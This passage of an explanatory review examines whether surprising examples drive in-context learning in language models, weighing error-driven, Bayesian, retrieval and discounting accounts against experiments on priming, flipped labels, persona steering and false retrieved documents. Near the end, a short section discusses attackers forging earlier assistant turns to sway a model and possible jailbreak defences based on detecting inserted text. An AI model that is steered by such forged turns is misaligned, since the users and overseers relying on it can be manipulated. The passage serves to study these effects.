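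### Why surprisal cancels out

Suppose a reader is choosing between hypotheses A and B and then sees an example x. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability of A:

P(A | x) = P(x | A) P(A) / P(x)

The formula for B has the same denominator. Dividing the first formula by the second removes P(x), and taking logarithms gives

log [P(A | x) / P(B | x)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

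So the posterior log-odds (the log-odds after the example) equal the prior log-odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. The term that cancelled, P(x), determines the surprisal. The misspelling in the first section could therefore be very surprising and still change nothing, because it was equally improbable in both kinds of list.

In the same example, "cold" had a surprisal of 2 bits and raised the probability of "a list of opposites" from 0.2 to 0.8. The usual measure of such a change in belief is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the log of each hypothesis's new probability divided by its old one, averaged using the new probabilities. Here it is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8), or 1.2 bits. The other 0.8 bits are the surprisal that would remain, on average, if the reader already knew what kind of list it was. For a misspelling with a probability of 1 in 1,024 in either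 kind of list, all 10 bits would remain, because seeing it doesn't change the probability of either hypothesis.

*Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) calls the part that updates beliefs "Bayesian surprise". Some psycholinguists treat Bayesian surprise and surprisal as the same quantity, because Roger Levy showed in 2008 that a word's surprisal equals the change in a reader's beliefs about the sentence's structure. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes this result. The equality holds when each candidate structure includes the words, so that a new word either fits a structure or rules it out. For a looser hypothesis, such as "the writer is careless", surprisal is only an upper limit on how much the text can change the reader's beliefs.

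### When a Bayesian reader shows the inverse frequency effect

Whether a Bayesian reader responds more to unexpected examples depends on what the reader is uncertain about. Suppose first that the reader is weighing two fixed hypotheses, and an example is four times as probable under one as under the other. If the hypothesis it favours started with a probability of 0.01, the odds go from 1:99 to 4:99, and the probability rises to 0.039. If that hypothesis started at 0.5, the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, and the probability rises to 0.8.

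Now suppose the reader wants to estimate how often a speaker uses a certain sentence structure, and the frequency could be anything from 0 to 100%. Such beliefs are commonly described with a Beta distribution, which works like a tally of earlier uses and non-uses. Beta(1,9) corresponds to one use and nine non-uses, so the reader expects the structure 10% of the time. One more use makes the tally 2 to 9 and raises the expectation to 2/11, or 18.2%. For a reader with Beta(9,1), one more use raises the expectation only from 90% to 10/11, or 90.9%.

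| What is uncertain | Before | After | Gain in probability | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two hypotheses is true | 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.029 | 2 bits |
| Which of two hypotheses is true | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2 bits |
| How frequent a structure is | 0.10 | 0.182 | 0.082 | 1 bit |
| How frequent a structure is | 0.90 | 0.909 | 0.009 | 0.15 bits |

When a model weighs two fixed hypotheses, the less expected one gains less probability but the same log-odds. If the model is instead estimating an unknown frequency, the less expected structure gains more in both probability and log-odds. This larger gain is the inverse frequency effect, and it can occur without a separate error signal.

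The second case is equivalent to a delta rule. The new expectation equals the old one plus 1/11 of the prediction error, so an expectation of 0.10 rises to 0.10 + 0.90/11 = 0.182, and one of 0.90 rises to 0.90 + 0.10/11 = 0.909. The inverse frequency effect alone therefore can't distinguish this view from the error-driven one, in models or in people. *A hierarchical Bayesian model for syntactic priming* (Xu and Futrell, 2024) offers a Bayesian explanation of the human effect, in which a reader tracks which structures each verb tends to take and combines these tendencies into an expectation about the structure in general.

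The two views differ in what sets the learning rate. For a Bayesian reader, the rate is 1/(n + 1), where n is the size of the tally, so it falls as evidence accumulates. A reader with Beta(10,90) also expects the structure 10% of the time and is just as surprised to see it, but seeing it once raises the expectation only from 0.10 to 0.109. A delta rule with a fixed rate would change the expectation by the same amount in both cases. An experiment could therefore distinguish the views by keeping the surprisal constant and varying the amount of evidence behind the model's expectation.

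### How training determines which case applies

Small transformers can learn to behave like either kind of reader. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained them on sequences of balls drawn from imaginary urns, each with its own mixture of ball types. A model can predict the next ball by working out which training urn the sequence came from, as in the case with fixed hypotheses. The researchers call this memorising. A model can also allow for any mixture and count the balls so far, as in the case with an unknown frequency, which they call generalising.

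Models mostly memorised when trained on few urns and mostly generalised when trained on many. With an intermediate number, a model often began by generalising and switched to memorising as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Memorising fits the training data better but is more complex, and networks tend to learn simpler solutions first. A formula with three fitted constants predicted the models' behaviour across training runs. In the urn task, the rank correlation between the formula's predictions and the models' averaged 0.97, and the formula did similarly well on regression problems.

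If this carries over to language models, surprise might matter for some behaviours and not for others. The frequency of a sentence structure varies between writers, so it would be useful for a model to estimate it, and the model would show the inverse frequency effect. A model that chooses between a few familiar characters, such as a polite assistant and a rude one, would be closer to the case with fixed hypotheses, where being unexpected does not make an example more influential. The two cases differ in degree, since a large set of finely spaced hypotheses behaves like an unknown frequency. Wurgaft and colleagues tested only small models on the kinds of sequences those models had trained on, and these conditions are very different from a chatbot's.

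### Changing the prior and the evidence separately

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied the log-odds equation to real language models. They asked each model whether it would say certain statements, after a prompt containing up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted a persona. Their main test used five personas that models normally avoid, such as a narcissistic one. They also added steering vectors for each persona to the models' internal activity. In their theory, the examples supply evidence, and steering changes the prior.

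The theory predicts that the two effects add up in log-odds:

log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and b is the model's starting tendency. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the data. If b is −6 bits and steering adds 4 bits, then without examples, steering raises the probability of the persona from about 1.5% to 20%. If examples have already added 4 bits, the same steering raises it from 20% to 80%. A small increase in steering or in the number of examples can therefore change behaviour suddenly.

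For Llama 3.1 8B, the equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The equation also predicted how many examples it took for the persona to become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. The researchers also tested two other models of similar size. These results are good evidence that the effects of different sources add up in log-odds, at least for choices between two options.

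These results are weaker evidence that the model weighs each example by its likelihood ratio. All the examples fitted the target persona, so the experiment varied the number of examples but not how strongly each one favoured it. Independent pieces of evidence of equal strength should add equal amounts of log-odds, but the exponent 1 − α makes later examples count for less. Bigelow and colleagues took this discount from earlier measurements of how models respond to long prompts. The discount doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, and a delta rule would also give later examples less effect as the behaviour became expected. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the prior from the behaviour they wanted to explain. They fitted the equation to averages over many prompts, which can look more orderly than the responses to any single prompt.

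### Updates of the wrong size

Coin flips allow a stricter test, because the correct answer is known. If every bias is equally likely at first, the probability that the next flip is heads, after t flips, should be the number of heads plus 1, divided by t + 2. Eight heads in ten flips should give 0.75. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly followed Bayesian updates and went wrong mainly because they started with skewed priors. The flips in the prompt also affected the models' predictions more than explicit statements about the coin's bias did.

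*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found less support for this view. It tested seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, by showing them up to 100 coin flips one at a time. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved towards 0% or 100% when the evidence justified only a moderate prediction. Some of the error came from presenting the flips as a conversation, since the smaller models could respond differently to the same flips in a single prompt.

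Models may also give surprising evidence too much weight. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) compared people, language models and a Bayesian program on questions such as which of several runners is fastest. When a fast runner lost once to a slower one, some language models treated the two as equally fast or reversed their ranking, even though the other races suggested the first runner was faster. People's answers were closer to the Bayesian program's. The researchers call this analysis tentative, and it rests partly on reading individual answers. If it holds up, surprise influences language models more than the evidence justifies, which would favour the error-driven view.

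### The martingale objection

A Bayesian reader can't learn anything from its own guesses. For example, the reader with a Beta(1,9) prior expects a structure with probability 0.10. If this reader imagines the next sentence, the expectation rises to 0.182 in the 10% of cases where the imagined sentence has the structure and falls to 0.091 in the other 90%, so the average is still 0.10. This is called the martingale property, and the predictions of any Bayesian reader that treats the order of the examples as irrelevant must have it.

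In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether language models learn from a prompt in a Bayesian way. They gave models such as Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of observations, let them generate more, and checked whether the predictions drifted. With 50 coin flips in the prompt and 25 generated flips, most models passed, although GPT-4 failed for two of three coins. Failures were more common with 100 generated flips. On numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a task about symptoms and diseases in ordinary language. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

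The researchers acknowledge that long runs are a harsh test. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. They therefore concentrated on shorter runs, but some models failed those too. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids part of the problem by applying the test directly to the model's probabilities instead of relying only on samples.

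The objection also counts against a delta rule with a fixed learning rate. This rule has the martingale property because its errors average zero when the outcomes are drawn from its own predictions. A model that drifts is therefore neither an exact Bayesian reader of this kind nor an exact delta-rule learner.

The order of the examples can distinguish the readers with Beta distributions from the delta rule. Order makes no difference to those readers, whereas the delta rule's fixed learning rate gives recent examples more weight. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reviews earlier evidence that models weight examples by their position and are Bayesian only on average over different orders. This looks more like the delta rule. But in ordinary text the latest sentences are often the best guide to what follows, so a Bayesian reader trained on such text could reasonably give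 them more weight too. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly argue that the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian.

### Models that reason before they answer

Much of this evidence comes from models that answer immediately. Filbry and colleagues compared models with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. In one task, the models had to identify an invented protein class from up to six experiments. The prompt gave the prior probabilities and exact statistical descriptions of all eight classes, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer.

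Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the right class far less probability than an ideal Bayesian reader did. The newer ones often picked the most probable class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer. In a harder version with no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed with reasoning alone but matched the ideal reader once it could run code.

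Current models can do Bayesian inference when a prompt lays out the hypotheses and asks for probabilities. Weighing hypotheses automatically while reading a demonstration is a different ability, and the models' failures without reasoning suggest that this automatic process is only roughly Bayesian. Pre-training may improve it, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found more coherent updates in larger and more capable models that had only been pre-trained.

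### Latent causes and the peak at moderate surprise

So far, the hypotheses have been fixed in advance, but a learner can also conclude that it is in a new situation. In theories of latent-cause inference, animals assume that hidden causes produce what they observe, and infer which cause is active. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, an animal updates an old memory when it infers that the old cause is active again, and forms a new memory when no known cause predicts the observations well enough.

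This would explain why fear often returns after treatment. If a tone has always preceded a shock, repeating the tone without the shock reduces an animal's fear, but the fear tends to come back after a few weeks. *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) models an experiment by Samuel Gershman and colleagues. Rats received three pairings of a tone and a shock, and a day later they heard the tone 24 more times. One group received no more shocks, a second received five at increasing intervals, and a third received five at decreasing intervals. Fear returned least in the second group.

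In the model, the three pairings raise the old cause's predicted probability of a shock from 5% to 79%. A tone without a shock then has a probability of 21% under the old cause and 95% under a new one, a likelihood ratio of about 4.6 in favour of a new cause. So when the shocks stop abruptly, the model assigns the safe tones to a new cause, and the old fear remains. When the shocks fade out gradually, the model assigns all the trials to the old cause and lowers the probability of a shock under that cause.

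Song and colleagues needed a Rescorla-Wagner rule within each cause because a simple count of shocks could not distinguish the second and third groups, which had received the same number. They also added other assumptions and adjusted the parameters to fit the results, and even then the model reproduced only the ranking of the groups. The best-fitting account in this case combines two of the four views: evidence determines which belief to update, and prediction error determines by how much.

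This combination predicts that an old belief will change most after a moderate surprise. Suppose a passenger expects a bus at a certain time, and actual arrival times usually have a standard deviation of about one minute. There is a 10% chance that a new timetable applies, under which the standard deviation is 10 minutes. The passenger adjusts the time expected under the old timetable by 30% of the error, multiplied by the probability that the old timetable still applies.

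| Error (minutes) | Probability that the old timetable applies | Change in the old expectation (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 5 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 |

At first, larger errors change the passenger's expectation more. Beyond two or three minutes, the passenger increasingly attributes the error to a new timetable and leaves the old expectation unchanged. Research on memory describes a similar pattern. The review *Memory persistence* reports that a moderate prediction error can make an established memory open to change. *The Predictive Processing Model of EMDR*, which concerns a psychotherapy for trauma, adds that too small an error leaves the memory unchanged and too large an error creates a new one.

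The peak applies only to the old belief. A passenger who infers a new timetable may completely change when they leave home, for as long as it seems to apply. Similarly, a very strange prompt might lead a language model to treat the conversation as a special situation, behave quite differently within it, and return to its usual behaviour when the topic changes. Mildly surprising examples might change its usual behaviour more than very strange ones. Researchers would have to test the model on unrelated tasks later in the same conversation to find such a peak. The language-model experiments in this section measured only responses to the task at hand, so they could not have detected it.

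## The views that surprise matters little or makes models discount an example

The previous two views both assume that the model learns from demonstrations. On the retrieval view, a demonstration mainly cues a task the model has already learned or provides material to copy. On the discounting view, a surprising example has less effect because the model may treat it as a mistake or a trick.

### How attention copies from a prompt

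An attention head, one of the units that carry out attention in a transformer, uses a softmax to convert match scores into weights, just as the model's last step converts token scores into probabilities. Three earlier tokens with scores of 4, 2 and 0 get weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. This calculation doesn't include surprisal. Surprisal could still matter if earlier layers computed it and adjusted the scores, but the mechanism doesn't require that.

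Some heads, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If "Okafor" came after "Mrs" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Okafor" more probable after the next "Mrs". A head in an earlier layer first records at each token which token came before it, so "Okafor" is marked as following "Mrs". At the next "Mrs", the induction head finds the token with that mark and copies it. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that this works whatever the tokens are. They also described a looser version, in which the model finds something similar earlier in the text and completes the sequence by analogy.

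Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested exact copying with sequences of random words, which no model could have memorised. The models saw ten random words and a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first ten again, and had to produce the target. Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters succeeded 98.6% to 99.9% of the time. Accuracy was lower for rarer tokens in models of every size, although the researchers could only estimate rarity from a token's position in the model's vocabulary.

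Surprise could strengthen copying even if models don't copy rare tokens more accurately, because accuracy is a poor measure of how much an example changes a model's predictions. A rare token whose probability rises from one in a million to 0.90 gains 23 bits of log-odds, while a more common one that rises from one in a thousand to 0.99 gains only about 17.

Plain copying can give a less expected label a larger effect, even though copying doesn't measure surprise. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to 20 examples, and the model's probability for each label matches that label's share of the examples. If one example has the label B, adding another raises B's share from 5% to 9.5%, a gain of 1 bit in log-odds. If ten examples already have that label, adding another raises its share from 50% to 52.4%, a gain of only 0.14 bits.

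### Recognising a task and learning one

A demonstration can help a model in two ways. In task recognition, the model identifies a task it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new relation between inputs and answers from the examples themselves. Pan and colleagues separated the two in 2023. *Prior Forgetting and In-Context Overfitting* (Lee, 2025) gives the example of English words paired with their French translations. A model can recognise from a few such pairs that it should translate the next word, but it can translate "cheese" only because it has already learned some French.

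Recognising a task resembles the choice between hypotheses that the evidence-weighing view describes. But a familiar format might be enough to trigger recognition, without the model weighing how well each example fits each task.

The best-known evidence for recognition comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022). They tested six models, including GPT-3, on tasks such as classifying sentiment. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, and replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. In some settings, models kept more than 90% of the benefit of demonstrations even when every label was wrong, although one model lost nearly 10 points on classification.

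Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the format, the kind of input and the possible answers. A wrong label should usually be more surprising than a right one, so the smaller effect of wrong labels is hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn most from what surprises them.

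Yoo and colleagues replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022). Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026) summarises this and related work as showing that the relation between inputs and labels does matter under the right conditions. Random labels are also a weak test of task learning. In a task with two labels, about half of the random ones are correct, and the correct and incorrect ones push the model in opposite directions. The model could therefore respond strongly to each label while its predictions change little overall.

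### Flipped labels

Flipped labels are a better test because they all support the same rule. If the prompt labels every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive", a model that learns the rule should swap the labels on nearly every new review too. Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that very large models could eventually learn the flipped rule, while smaller ones kept to the labels' usual meanings.

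Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test with eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on some of the tasks, always scored against the true labels.

| Task | No examples | 8 correct examples | 8 flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
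| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| Topic of news articles | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

On sentiment, flipped examples reduced accuracy to about chance. The model didn't ignore the labels, but it didn't learn the reversed rule either, since that would have brought accuracy close to zero. Krishna Kumar's main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

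The task with pairs of questions supports the retrieval view more directly. Eight examples with wrong labels raised accuracy by 31 points, nearly as much as eight with correct labels. The model had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so the examples may mostly have corrected a bias towards one answer.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested could learn flipped labels, including Mamba2, which has only 1.3 billion parameters. Krishna Kumar's models had less success, perhaps partly because the prompts contained at most eight examples and an instruction to classify the texts in the ordinary way. Mamba2 is a state-space model, which compresses the text so far into a state of fixed size instead of keeping every past token. Softmax attention therefore isn't necessary for learning flipped labels, though transformers may still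 depend on it.

### Answers from the demonstrated list

Liu's own experiments show that the set of labels in a prompt can strongly limit the answer. Six models without instruction tuning read eight animal descriptions, each labelled "cat" or "dog". With balanced labels, they identified descriptions of dogs 51% to 86% of the time. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", this fell to between 0% and 12%.

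Liu then replaced the labels with five nonsense words. Four models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account, because a reader should learn nothing from varied nonsense. But a reader can learn that this list uses nonsense words as labels, so a model that weighs hypotheses could behave the same way.

In Qwen3 8B, accuracy on dogs was 0% with eight "cat" labels and 42% when one of the eight was "dog". A lone "dog" among seven "cats" is the most surprising label in the prompt. Its large effect could come from its prediction error, as the error-driven view holds, or from adding "dog" to the list of possible answers, as the retrieval view holds. Liu's experiment can't distinguish between them.

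In Llama 3.2 1B, the middle layers favoured the correct animal almost every time, even when all the labels were "cat", but later layers replaced it with the demonstrated label. So the model still had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it in its output. Chat formatting reduced the effect in one instruction-tuned model, and the result varied between model families.

### Class averages and fading priors

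A model that combines its examples may do so by averaging them. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) gave eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models sentences that each had one of two labels. They derived the labels from the models' own internal activity so that ordinary word meanings would help less, then compared six simple learning methods to see which best predicted the models' answers.

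A prototype method described the models best. It averages the examples of each class and assigns a new sentence to the class with the nearer average. The methods it outperformed included online gradient descent, which is error-driven, and a Bayesian version of class averages. Some of the other methods would have classified the sentences more accurately, so the models weren't making the best use of their examples.

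A class average shifts more when an example's input is unusual, regardless of whether the model expected its label. Suppose four examples of class A have an average of 2 on some scale. A fifth example at 7 moves the average to 3, while one at 3 moves it only to 2.2. Under a delta rule, neither example would change anything if the model had fully expected its label. The comparison by Xiong and colleagues is some of the best evidence against the error-driven view, but it covers only an artificial task with two classes.

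Training may also affect how much a model relies on its examples. Lee studied a very small transformer with two adjustable numbers, whose estimate of a rule is proportional to

αμ + κw

Here μ is the average rule in the training data, w is the rule in the prompt's examples, α is the strength of task recognition, and κ is the strength of task learning. Early in training, α and κ both grew. Later, α shrank towards zero while κ kept growing, which Lee calls prior forgetting. The model then did worse when the examples followed a different rule from the question, and error rose similarly in a more practical transformer. If this carries over to language models, longer training could make them follow misleading examples more closely, however surprising the examples are.

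If α and κ add up to 1, the formula equals μ + κ(w − μ), a delta rule with prediction error w − μ. The views can therefore overlap, because a model that simply mixes a remembered rule with a demonstrated one can look as if it corrects errors.

### Choosing examples

People who build prompts often choose demonstrations that resemble the question. Indirect evidence favours this over choosing surprising ones. When Min and colleagues used texts from outside the task, performance usually fell. Those texts were both less similar to the question and presumably more surprising, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

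Studies of example selection also usually measure which examples improve accuracy, and these may not be the ones that change behaviour most. A surprising label could change the answers a lot and make them worse. Someone who wants a model to misbehave might therefore choose quite different examples from someone who wants it to do well.

### Rejection and discounting

A model that rejects an implausible claim hasn't necessarily discounted it. Suppose a reader finds a drug's maximum dose in a document. Documents of this kind are right 95% of the time, and a wrong one has a 1 in 100 chance of giving this particular number. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.01), or 1,900, which adds 10.9 bits to the log-odds that the dose is correct.

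| Probability of the dose before reading | Probability after reading |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 66% |
| 0.01% | 16% |

The reader would accept the first two doses and reject the third, even while giving the document the same weight each time. In real discounting, the reader gives the document less weight because a very strange number makes it less credible, for example by making it look like a joke or a trap. The discounting view is then a special case of weighing evidence, in which one hypothesis is that the source can't be trusted. Most studies report only how often models adopt a false claim, which doesn't show whether a model gave the document less weight or found the claim less likely to begin with.

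*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured adoption with 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and names. The researchers first asked each of six models for its own answer, then supplied a document in which they had changed the correct answer by varying amounts. The changed numbers ranged from a tenth of the correct value to ten times it. The changed names ranged from slightly wrong to comical, so "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface".

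When the model's own answer was correct and the document's was false, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31% of the time. But adoption fell as the false answer got further from the truth. On a question about the drug olanzapine, GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg, and it accepted 45 mg from a document but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Distance can't fully explain this, because GPT-4o also rejected 12 mg, which is closer to 20 mg than 45 mg is.

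Adoption also fell as models became more confident, by about 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject, for each 10-point rise in the probability a model had assigned to its own answer. A document that contradicts a confident belief is more surprising, so both results link surprise to less adoption. Neither result measures surprisal directly, because the plots show how far the false answer is from the correct answer, which often differs from the model's own answer, and the analysis leaves out the probability of the false answer.

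### Newer models and false documents

The pattern continues in more recent models. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to ignore a passage and answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage matched its stored knowledge, 33.7% when the passage was false but plausible, and 71.8% when it was false and implausible. A plausible passage might attribute the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to the planet's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party. GPT-5.2 was also less likely to follow implausible passages when told to rely only on the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower than with passages that matched its stored knowledge.

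Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, studied how a model's resistance to false information depends on what it knows. Five models answered 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, and Wikipedia page views measured how well known each fact was. The models then saw a sentence with a false answer. In another version, they first saw their own earlier answer as a previous turn in the conversation. In a smaller test, they were told to use their own knowledge and ignore the document. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

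| Model | False sentence alone, well-known facts | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

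Most models accepted the false sentence almost every time if they saw it alone, even for well-known facts. This doesn't show that they believed it, since they may have reasonably interpreted the task as answering from the supplied text. When the false sentence came after the model's own answer, four of the five models resisted it much more for well-known facts than for obscure ones. That version also included a statement that a new source disagreed, which may explain some of the resistance. For Claude, GPT and Gemini, the instruction to use their own knowledge had by far the largest effect. How surprising a claim is may therefore matter less than how the model interprets its task.

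A model can also do what the user asks while warning that a document looks wrong. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested this in five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They chose questions that every model could usually answer correctly and wrote documents supporting a wrong answer. The models then had to use these documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet.

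The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. They also went along with the task more often when the document was plausible, but almost all of this effect came from Sonnet 5. In a separate multiple-choice test, the most common failure was adopting the false answer without mentioning any conflict. The models rated the documents' plausibility themselves, so the study is better evidence that their judgements are consistent than that experts would agree with them.

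These results seem to conflict with the inverse frequency effect in structural priming. This may be because a sentence structure can't be false, so a reader has no reason to reject an unusual one, whereas an unusual claim about a drug dose may well be a mistake. If so, surprise could strengthen the effect of examples that show how to write and weaken the effect of examples that contain doubtful claims.

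### Models' recognition of their own text

To discount surprising text, a model would need some internal record of how surprising the text was. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found such a record in Llama 3.1 70B. It also found that models respond differently to their own writing after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Their main measure was entropy, the average surprisal of the next token under the model's own predictions. It is low when the model gives one token nearly all the probability. Five post-trained models read answers to the same 20 prompts, written by themselves and by each other. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The version of Llama without post-training did not show this difference. The difference was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached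 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion (1 nat is about 1.4 bits).

To see how surprise affects entropy, the researchers kept a text fixed and added one more token, which ranged from very likely to unlikely. The change in entropy approximately followed

ΔH/H = a(S − H)/H + β

Here S is the surprisal of the added token and H is the entropy before it, so S − H is how much more surprising the token was than the model expected. The model became less certain about what would follow when a token was more surprising than expected. In a chat format, β was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected. Pushing the model's internal activity towards the pattern for high surprise also raised entropy, which suggests that the internal record of surprise has a causal role.

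A similar effect appeared when the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer. When the user asked about any food and the answer already began with "Haggis is", the model was less certain throughout the rest of its answer than when the user asked about haggis. This held for all eight topics tested.

When asked, Llama 3.1 70B could also report that someone else had started its answer, but this ability didn't depend on the record of surprise. When the researchers replaced the stored activity for the user's question with activity from a question about haggis, the model mostly stopped reporting the inserted opening. Changing only the part related to surprise and entropy had no effect. The model seems to have compared the answer with what it had been preparing to write about, and only when it had to give a verdict.

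These results could matter when an attacker writes a false conversation in which the model appears to have already given certain answers. G. and Lindsey did not test whether false answers have less influence than real ones, so the next two possibilities are inferences. A post-trained model might detect that the false answers are unlike its own writing and give them less weight. It might equally become less certain about what to do next, which could make it easier to influence. G. and Lindsey suggest that sensitivity to inserted text could support a defence against some jailbreaks, but they used simple prompts and models well behind the best of 2026.

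Researchers could test this by repeating Jeripity Venkata's conversations but replacing the model's own answers with another model's. The answers would have to be fairly long, because a short one, such as a film director's name, looks the same whichever model wrote it.

### Separating the four views

Most of the experiments in this section changed several things at once. For example, a dose of 300 mg is both more surprising and less plausible than one of 45 mg. To distinguish between the four views, researchers would need to change an example's surprisal without changing its similarity to the question, its format or its plausibility.

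Invented categories would make this easier. Suppose a prompt describes imaginary creatures, each of which is either a dax or a wug. The stated share of wugs is half in one version of the prompt and one in ten in another. Both versions include the same demonstration, which describes a creature and labels it a wug. If the model's predictions match the stated frequencies, the label has a surprisal of 1 bit in the first version and 3.3 bits in the second. The label isn't implausible in either version, because there are no facts about these creatures for it to contradict.

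The model then classifies a similar creature. Researchers would measure how much adding the demonstration to the prompt changes the log-odds of its answer. In another version, half of the creatures are again wugs, but the prompt adds that a careless assistant wrote the labels. This makes the label less reliable but keeps its surprisal at 1 bit.

| View | Effect of making wugs rarer | Effect of a careless source |
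|---|---|---|
| Error-driven | Stronger push, by a factor of about 1.8 | No change |
| Evidence-weighing | No change if the model trusts the stated frequencies | Weaker push |
| Retrieval | No change | No change |
| Discounting | Weaker push if surprise alone causes distrust, otherwise no change | Weaker push |

The factor of 1.8 is the ratio of the two prediction errors, 0.9 and 0.5. Stating the frequencies is better than showing them through many labelled examples because, given such examples, a model that only copied labels would also respond more to the rarer label.

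## Whether language models show blocking and latent inhibition

Animal psychologists also had to work out whether animals learn about a cue because the outcome surprises them, or simply because the cue and the outcome keep occurring together. Blocking was one of the experiments that separated these explanations, and the same design can help to separate the four views of language models.

Suppose a prompt shows cue A followed by an outcome eight times, then cues A and B together followed by the same outcome eight times, and finally B alone. A model that copies will predict the outcome again, because it followed B every time. A model that learns by a delta rule will have learned almost nothing about B, because A already predicted the outcome. A model that weighs evidence should be unsure about B, since A could account for every outcome.

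The delta rule and evidence-weighing make different predictions when the two phases are reversed. In this design, called backward blocking, A and B first occur together with the outcome, and then A alone occurs with the outcome. Someone who feels ill after eating prawns and peanuts, and later after eating only prawns, has less reason to suspect the peanuts. But a simple delta rule updates only the cues that are present, so the second phase does not change its prediction for B.

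Latent inhibition is harder to interpret. Suppose a cue appears ten times without an outcome and then five times with one. A simple delta rule would treat this cue like a new one, but a model that averages its examples or counts evidence would respond less to it, because the outcome followed it only 5 times out of 15. Slower learning about a familiar cue would therefore be evidence against a simple delta rule, but it wouldn't show that the language model had stopped attending to the cue.

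| View | Blocking | Backward blocking | Slower learning about a familiar cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-driven, fixed learning rate | Yes | No | No |
| Error-driven, changing attention | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evidence-weighing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieval | No | No | Yes |

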